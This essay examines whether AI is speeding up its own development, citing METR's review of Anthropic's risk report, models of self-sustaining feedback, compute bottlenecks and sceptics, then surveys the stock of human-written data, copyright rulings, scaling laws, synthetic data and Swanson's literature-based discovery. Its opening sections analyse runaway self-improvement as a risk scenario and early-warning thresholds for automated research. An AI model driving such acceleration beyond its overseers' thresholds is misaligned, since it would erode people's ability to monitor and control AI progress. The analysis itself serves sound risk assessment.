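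Even if the reports were accurate, they wouldn't imply twelvefold progress. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled what this might mean for research speed, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his model. The argument depends on the work that isn't coding. Suppose that work used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much of it as before. Then even if coding took no time at all, engineers could only produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that AI also sped up the other work, or that engineers now merge a lot of code that needs less thought and may be worth less.

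METR's conclusions are also hard for anyone else to check. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

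This may be a good reason to keep the evidence private, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment, especially about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Some of the models are private too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks that argument is indefensible once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

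### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic gave a lower estimate in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, writing that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

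Calling 1.97 "not yet 2" is defensible, but it gives readers a poor idea of how close the figure is to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

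METR's figure of about two for October doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, because it covers acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, its contribution would still be short of a doubling. But the uncertainty is large enough for informed people to disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing in November that it might soon cross that threshold.

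### Research tasks that agents still fail

The human role seems larger when agents attempt a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can do competent engineering and still produce research that specialists won't accept.

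In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's tests on real research tasks. He judged that the results stayed flat even as OpenAI used far more AI in its research. Overall progress could still be faster, since agents can save researchers time on coding without getting better at the hardest parts of a project. But the flat results are evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI shows it can replace the researchers.

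AI shows signs of improvement at one of those harder parts, choosing what to try next. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and also report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

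According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to model training. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A runaway acceleration requires each gain to raise the rate of progress further, whereas a company can double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up AI progress even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The observed acceleration doesn't by itself show that this is happening, because those inputs were growing the whole time.

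Their condition corresponds to an exponent r above 1 in the growth equation that Ord uses. They rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. In Jones's model it equals λ/β, so it falls if discoveries get harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier study of the historical record for software, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found that software progress doesn't accelerate without additional feedback loops. AI systems that do research could provide one.

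For the current return to research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have been tripling each year, which makes the return about 1. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, which means that algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient add 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The condition then becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x, the gain in research effort from each extra ECI point, must be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. Switching from the older model to the newer one would therefore have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

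They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Engineers later claimed a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. The true figure was probably lower, because they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate and people's work is only part of what research needs. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

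The calculation is careful, but its inputs are very uncertain, and changing one of them can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%. But research effort may have been growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

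The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the recent gain could be higher. If staff productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, as METR's newer figures suggest, the gain would exceed 15% per ECI point unless the models were at least about five points apart. The doubling is self-reported, however, and METR has warned about that kind of evidence, so it is a reason to measure the effect again but does not show that the threshold has been passed.

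Choosing experiments better could also help, because it gets more progress from the same computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill, called "research taste," in AI systems against that of human experts. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their calculation. With it included, *TasteVal* finds that algorithmic progress would sustain itself whenever the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. The result assumes a fully automated laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. The tests also used experiments that ran on a single chip with quick, reliable scoring, which are much easier to judge than experiments on the scale of a leading company.

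### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI researchers may also run short of computers for their experiments, and even a million more of them would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

How limited depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write the relationship as

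R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where R is research effort, E is computing power for experiments and N is the amount of research labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. Start with E = N = 1 and increase research labour a thousandfold without adding any chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold, because the extra researchers find ways to learn more from each experiment. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and no number of researchers could make it do so.

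In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. The result depends on how they specify the model, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Part of the problem is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If small experiments remain a good guide to huge models, clever researchers can learn a lot with a fixed supply of chips. Otherwise, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments every year.

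Some algorithms may also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until T rises too, so progress from a burst of AI research would stall until someone built more data centres. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave this neatly, but evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales makes such a stall a serious concern.

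AI may also speed up only some parts of the research, and the remaining parts would then limit the overall gain, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect temporary "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easy to check. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it could be the start of runaway growth or a temporary spurt in the easiest part of the work.

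METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if there are no such bottlenecks at today's speed, some could appear at ten times the speed.

### The claim that nothing supports an intelligence explosion

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis took the strongest sceptical position in late 2025, writing in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described (El Louadi, 2025). He argued that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles, that humans had conceived every major advance in AI design, and that performance had followed smooth curves with no sign that AI was speeding up its own progress.

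He was right that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion, and nobody has since. But his two charts poorly support the stronger claim. The first shows an "observed" trajectory of model error that he calculated by putting the growth in training compute into a known scaling law, so the line would have been smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, but gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

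He also expected the effort needed for each improvement to fall if an intelligence explosion were under way, but effort can rise during one if the supply of AI researchers rises faster. His paper is dated 30 November 2025, and METR's measurements show that Anthropic's progress had already begun to speed up that October. This is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, which is the first thing the theory requires, although one company's acceleration with humans still in charge isn't an intelligence explosion.

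The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman made a more durable objection after seeing many of the 2026 results. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI can improve parts of its own machinery. His examples include AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model. But he considers this "a radically different achievement" from a process that sustains itself without human direction. He compares this work with attempts to make life in the laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the components but can't get them to keep one another going.

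The comparison is less discouraging than he suggests. Chemists don't have a working artificial cell to improve, but AI companies have a working research process in which people do what the machines can't. The companies can hand over one task at a time and see whether progress continues. An acceleration could also sustain itself with people still involved, as long as it didn't need more of them. Klainerman's doubt about new ideas is harder to answer. He asks what score a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, and expects fundamental changes in AI design to remain human work for the foreseeable future. If AI progress depends on such ideas, it can go only as fast as people come up with them, however quickly machines do everything else.

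## How much human information is recorded and how much a machine could read

Klainerman doubts that machines can supply fundamentally new ideas, but people have already recorded an enormous number of ideas. How much those records could raise a machine's intelligence depends on how much information they contain and how much of it the machine can access and learn from.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

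Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that by 2007 humankind could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes of optimally compressed information, or about 61 CD-ROMs per person. This capacity was 94% digital and was growing by 23% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 1.5 × 10²² bytes in 2026.

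Newer figures from the market research firm IDC are larger still, but they count all the data that people and machines create, capture, replicate and consume in a year (IDC, 2025). An older IDC forecast expected the total to rise from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). According to Statista, people kept only 2% of the data from 2020 into the following year.

Neither number is a good measure of how much there is to learn. Both include duplicates, and a film on a million phones takes up a million times the space of one copy but contains no more information. IDC's total also includes sensor readings and machine logs that nobody will ever look at. Video uses far more bytes than text to convey the same information. A high-definition stream at 5 megabits a second uses about 625,000 bytes each second, enough for roughly 100,000 words of English. Hilbert's 2014 article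 *What Is the Content of the World’s Technologically Mediated Information* found that the switch from analogue to digital didn't increase the share of audio and video.

All the text on the web comes to perhaps 12 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 0.004% of the world's data storage capacity in 2007.

### Counting the text in tokens

That figure for web text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study they later revised with data from 2024. They first estimated how many web pages Google indexes. Google doesn't publish this number, so they worked it out from common words. If a word appears in 1% of the pages in a large sample, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index must hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that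 is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Google's engineers estimated in 2010 that about 130 million distinct books existed. At 100,000 words each, they would contain only about 17 trillion tokens.

| Stock | Trillions of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| All distinct books (2010 count) | About 17 |
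| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 |
| Web pages that search engines list | 510 |
| Whole web, including pages behind logins | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to an equivalent amount of text | 300 |
| Video, converted in the same way | 1,350 |

The conversions for images and video are very rough. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image and each second of video as 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates of three tokens and several hundred.

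Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. A model can also learn from several passes over good text, which they treat as equivalent to having three to five times as much. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the study, gives the same central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. So the 300 trillion figure probably represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

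### From recorded to usable

Many records never reached the web. Most of the letters, ledgers and court files in the world's smaller archives, for example, have not been digitised. Analogue media held only 6% of stored information in 2007, but that was still about 1,400 times as many bytes as all the text on the web. Much of it was probably video tape and photographs, so we can't use this figure to estimate how much undigitised writing there is.

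Digitised records can still be out of reach. A novel may be on sale only as a protected e-book, and a state keeps its classified files on networks closed to outsiders. Even readers who pay for access may not have the right to process the text by machine. PYMNTS's *AI Copyright Rulings Put Data Governance on the Institutional Agenda* gives the example of a university whose journal subscription lets staff read the articles but may not let them feed years of those articles into an AI system.

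Private messages are probably the largest stock of this kind. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this came to 165 trillion tokens a year, but they seem to have multiplied by their rate of 0.8 words per token instead of dividing by it. Dividing gives about 260 trillion. They thought that training on such messages would be a grave violation of privacy, and rival companies hold the messages separately. Even adding over two quadrillion tokens from messages and closed platforms would postpone the shortage of text by only about a year and a half, because demand for data was growing so fast.

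A machine can have a file and be unable to read it, because a well-encrypted file looks like random noise without the key. Greater intelligence would help only if the machine used it to find the key or a flaw in the encryption method.

Finally, a readable record may not be usable. Scholars can copy the signs of Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, and can plausibly guess many of their sounds. But the surviving inscriptions are few and short, and nobody knows what language they record. Similarly, a table of measurements is hard to use if it omits the units.

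The stock also loses material. Between 2% and 16% of web links break each year, according to studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Some pages have only moved, but others are permanently lost. A superintelligence in 2050 couldn't read a page deleted in 2015 unless someone had kept a copy.

### Copyright rulings since 2025

Copyright covers much of the best writing that developers could otherwise obtain. In the United States, the dispute is about fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges mainly consider whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

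In June 2025, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. He didn't excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce, or over anything the company did after August 2025.

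Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, but on narrower grounds. He found that the thirteen authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books to train models will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The case continues over a claim that Meta distributed parts of pirated books to others while downloading them.

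In September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals ruling on AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use right to train a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. ROSS meant its tool to compete directly with Westlaw. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the tool only returned passages from existing judgments, and that the court distinguished it from systems that generate new text. The ruling therefore has little bearing on language models.

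In September 2026, OpenAI asked a court in New York to rule that training on news articles is fair use. In response, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief that training serves no new purpose and that a market for licences already exists (Copyright Alliance, 2026). The judge had not ruled by early November. In India, the Delhi High Court refused in July to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, but it also rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because the company's servers were abroad (Remfry & Sagar, *ANI v. OpenAI*, 2026).

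So far, US copyright law has made training on books more expensive but hasn't prevented it. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it. At $30 apiece, one copy of each of the 130 million books would cost about $4 billion, if all of them were for sale. An appeals court might reject Alsup's reasoning, and it wouldn't give developers access to records that nobody is willing to sell.

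### What it takes to read everything

Developers have already used a substantial part of the public text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and about 86 trillion in 2026. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, including some text that earlier models had written. It is hard to say whether any company has reached 86 trillion, because developers of leading models often keep the number secret.

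A training set of 36 trillion tokens is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion different tokens behind Epoch's estimate. This comparison is fairer than one with the 300 trillion available, which would make the share about an eighth, because the usual measure of a training set counts each piece of data only once, however often the model sees it, as Our World in Data (2026) explains. Epoch expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. That hasn't clearly happened yet, and the AI Index Report 2026 still cites the same range of dates, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

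Machines are fast enough to read all of it. A network performs about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable setting that it uses for that token) for each token it reads. A model with a trillion active parameters would therefore need

2 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ operations

for one pass over 300 trillion tokens. Training on them takes about three times as many, or 1.8 × 10²⁷, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. That is about 36 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A million chips doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 17 days to read the text and 52 days to train on it.

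A person who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 60 years would cover about 7 billion tokens. Reading the same 300 trillion tokens would take roughly 43,000 such lifetimes, so Kurzweil was right that no human could keep up.

A model trained on everything would not store all of it. The text would fill about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, while a trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 × 10¹². The text is 600 times larger than the model, and even very good compression shrinks English only about tenfold. The model probably won't retain a baptism that appears once in one register.

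Looking the register up avoids this problem. Lookup also reaches records that are newer than the model, or that an owner has opened for a single purpose. Mastering all records would therefore require both training, to supply the skill, and a searchable archive, to supply the details. But lookup works only if a person or program knows what to search for. A doctor's software assistant can look up a drug's side effects in seconds, but it won't retrieve an old paper on fish oil unless something suggests that fish oil might matter.

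Web browsing and training may also differ legally. In its request in New York, OpenAI defends its web-browsing tool separately from training, arguing in part that websites that don't opt out have implicitly agreed to the tool's use.

### Diminishing gains from more text

Each extra page teaches a model less than the one before, and researchers have measured roughly how much less. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained several hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the published constants didn't fit DeepMind's own data, and corrected them to

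L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it gets more text. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives these results:

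| Training tokens | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Reduction from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.073 | 1.923 | |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 1.881 | 0.042 |
| 150 trillion | 0.014 | 1.863 | 0.018 |
| 1,500 trillion | 0.006 | 1.855 | 0.008 |

Each tenfold increase in text divides the third term by about 2.3, so each increase brings a smaller reduction than the last. Going from 15 trillion to 150 trillion tokens raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token by about 2% on average. The original, uncorrected constants would have made that gain more than twice as large.

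Enlarging the model gets around this limit only temporarily. Epoch AI calculated that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, a bigger model could improve as much as it would from about a hundredfold increase in well-balanced training. Progress would then level off, because increasing N doesn't reduce the third term.

DeepMind's experiments used at most a few hundred billion tokens for most models, so the lower rows of the table extrapolate the formula well beyond the experiments. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so training on a collection of Sumerian tablets might hardly change it but greatly improve a model's knowledge of Sumer. A small fall in loss can sometimes accompany a large improvement at a particular task. Still, the formula makes it unlikely that another hundred trillion tokens of ordinary web pages would by themselves turn a good model into a superintelligence.

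### A stock of records and a flow of new data

A system can read the existing records thoroughly and reread the best of them, but after that the supply grows only as fast as people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Recorded information therefore can't sustain runaway improvement, in which each round must make the next one possible.

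In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a system's capability and r is the strength of the feedback. If reading everything doubled A, the system would start from a higher level, but r would stay the same. With k = 1, r = 1.1 and A starting at 1, the doubling would move the date when capability becomes infinite from year ten to about year 9.3. With r = 0.5, capability would never become infinite, and the doubling would only give the system a head start. A more capable system may learn more from rereading the same archive, which would spread the gain over several rounds, but the archive would still be finite.

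Machine-written text is the usual proposal for more training data, and it is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model that trains on its own unfiltered writing tends to lose whatever is rare. If a fact appears in one of every million sentences a model writes, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of half a million sentences will omit it, and a successor trained only on that sample would then not learn it. Over several rounds of such training, the text becomes steadily more uniform. Mixing in human writing reduces the damage.

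Synthetic data works much better when something other than the model can check it. If a model solves a mathematical problem once in a hundred attempts, it will almost certainly find a correct solution in 500 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. Training on that solution makes the model more likely to solve similar problems, and then slightly harder ones. The new information comes from the checker, which rejects the wrong attempts. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and the final result of each game was the check. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry, learned from computer-generated geometry problems without human examples.

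This flow is real and can grow with computing power, which human writing can't. It also fits the recent evidence better than a simple shortage of text does. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, where checking is easiest, while the stock of public writing was growing by a few per cent a year at most, by most guesses. Better methods also help. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because developers get more out of the same data. Epoch AI expects such innovations to keep progress going after the text runs out.

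It is still unclear how far the flow extends beyond mathematics, programming and games. No program can reliably check a judgment about the causes of a war, or whether a new drug is safe. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn by acting, observing and running experiments in the real world at some point if they are to surpass human knowledge of it. These take time, and running a million copies of the system would not shorten a drug trial that needs two years to show whether patients live longer.

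## What new knowledge can be drawn from existing records

Some discoveries can begin without a new experiment, because the facts behind them are already in print but nobody has connected them. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". The field of literature-based discovery, which searches for such knowledge, began with an example he published in 1986.

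### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Swanson, who wasn't a physician, began with the papers on the condition. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few of them reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red blood cells were stiff, which makes it harder for the cells to squeeze through narrow vessels. He then searched the literature on these properties of blood for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a parallel link through platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Platelets clump more in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping.

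Swanson joined the two sets of findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no paper had suggested. This was a good guess, but the papers didn't prove it. Thick blood might have been a result of the disease rather than a cause, or fish oil might have been too weak to help at any dose people would take.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a trial in 1988, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) gives the details. Thirty-two patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The researchers exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes.

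The benefit was limited to primary Raynaud's, the kind that occurs without another disease. In that group, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. They reported a p-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. An exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

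Swanson wrote in a 1989 letter that the trial supported his main point, that literatures that don't cite each other can be a source of new knowledge. One small trial gives that claim only weak support. The researchers also had their own reason to expect a benefit, since these fatty acids help blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood, so medical researchers may already have been close to the idea.

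In 1988 Swanson used the same method to connect magnesium with migraine through eleven separate links. For example, drugs that stop calcium from entering cells can help prevent migraine, and magnesium has a similar blocking effect. Later trials of magnesium had mixed results. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists two more of his cases, one connecting the hormone somatomedin C with the amino acid arginine and the other about viruses as weapons.

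### Why most connections lead nowhere

The search behind Swanson's examples is harder than it looks in hindsight. In what researchers call closed discovery, someone has already suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a reader can look for evidence linking it to Raynaud's. In open discovery, the reader starts with only the disease and has to find the treatment among everything that shares some intermediate link with it.

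*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested the open version of the search by computer, starting from only the condition. When the program ranked candidates by how many links they shared with the condition, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. A statistical measure of association put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. Swanson hadn't searched this way, so the ranks aren't evidence against his judgment. But a laboratory that tested the candidates in either order would have tested more than a thousand before fish oil.

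Many of the links are too general to be useful. Two subjects may share the words "blood" and "patient" without any interesting connection. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only medical records from before 1986 and found 1,852 concepts that might link Raynaud's to something else. Only 148 of them, or 8%, were useful. A program trained to recognise good links cut the list to 323 concepts, of which 49 were useful. This raised the useful share to 15% but discarded two-thirds of the useful links. With further filtering, fish oil rose from 141st place to 80th, and a different ranking rule put it 45th.

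False leads become a bigger problem when the search covers the whole literature. Suppose there are 20,000 medical concepts, which form about 200 million pairs, and one pair in a million points to a treatment that nobody has noticed. A filter that catches 90% of these pairs and wrongly passes 1% of the others would produce about 180 good leads and 2 million false ones.

A reader that understood the papers could do far better than a program that counts words. If it wrongly passed only one bad pair in 10,000, the 180 good leads would come with about 20,000 false ones. Only about one lead in 110 would then be good, and somebody would have to test them.

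### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about what a perfect reader could infer. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change in brightness, encoding pictures from an outside world. Years pass between pictures, and people use the time to work out the outside world's physics from very little data.

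Yudkowsky thought that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal, whose critique quotes the passage in full, notes that Yudkowsky said Newton's theory might still be the favourite, with relativity "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Bayes' rule tells an ideal reasoner how to compare two theories in the light of new data:

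odds after the video = odds before × P(video | relativity) / P(video | Newton).

P(video | relativity) is the probability of seeing that video if relativity is true. If the video is equally probable under both theories, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the viewer is.

Newton's law of gravity and general relativity predict the same video of a falling apple. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall in the first frame. It drops 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 by the third. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre, which changes its position in the third frame by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a quarter of the width of an atom. The corrections from relativity are smaller still, and one pixel might cover a millimetre. So the video isn't even precise enough to distinguish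 Newton's law from the simpler rule that things fall with constant acceleration.

The odds before the video then determine which theory is favored. These odds are commonly set by giving simpler theories more weight, halving the probability for every extra bit needed to write a theory down. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write than Einstein's equations. If the difference were 100 bits, relativity would start about 10³⁰ times less probable than Newton's law, and the video would not change that ratio. An ideal reasoner of this kind starts with every theory on its list, so relativity is "under consideration" before the first frame, along with an astronomical number of wrong theories.

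Defenders of the passage reply that a frame shows much more than an apple's path. A colour picture with a million pixels holds 24 million bits before compression, and each relevant yes-or-no fact can rule out up to half of the remaining theories. Yudkowsky himself suggested that a bent blade of grass might be enough. The pixels hold a good deal of information about light, shadows and the stiffness of grass, and people surely extract only part of it. But extra data help only where the theories make different predictions, and no webcam could detect a difference between how a blade of grass bends under Newton's gravity and how it bends under Einstein's.

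A better reply, from particle physics, is that quantum mechanics and special relativity lead almost inevitably to general relativity if a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity. A reasoner that already had good evidence for the first two theories might therefore need little more evidence to reach general relativity. But three frames of an apple are poor evidence for quantum mechanics or special relativity, because far simpler rules would produce the same pictures.

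The records available in 1911 contained much of what a sufficiently good reader would have needed to work out general relativity. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 43 arcseconds a century, a difference that Einstein's theory predicted. The geometry Einstein needed, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 1850s, was also in print.

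### What processing can't add, and why mathematics is different

Information theory has a general rule about this, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, D the data and T anything that a reader works out from the data. If the reader has no other source of information about W, then

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; D).

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, the reader's conclusions can't contain more information about the world than the data did. Anything the reader already knew counts as part of the data.

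Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports how a fair coin landed. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and no analysis of it can extract more. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, brings the total to about 0.74 bits. A reader who combines the two reports therefore knows more than someone who has read only one, even though analysis adds no information to either report. Swanson similarly combined the literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's, each of which held only part of the argument.

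The rule limits knowledge of the world. It largely does not apply to mathematics, because theorems follow from axioms that people already have. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, but finding them could still take today's computers longer than the age of the universe. The inequality does not account for computing time, so a theorem can be new to every mathematician and still add no information about the world in this technical sense.

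A machine that can reason but not collect new data can keep finding new mathematics for as long as it has computing power, but in medicine or history it can learn only what existing records imply. That could be a great deal, since nobody has read all the records together, but no theorem establishes how much.

### Why so much reading produced so few connections

Language models seemed well placed to do what Swanson did by hand, but for years they apparently did very little of it. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked why. In the version given in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), he says that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as these models have would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure.

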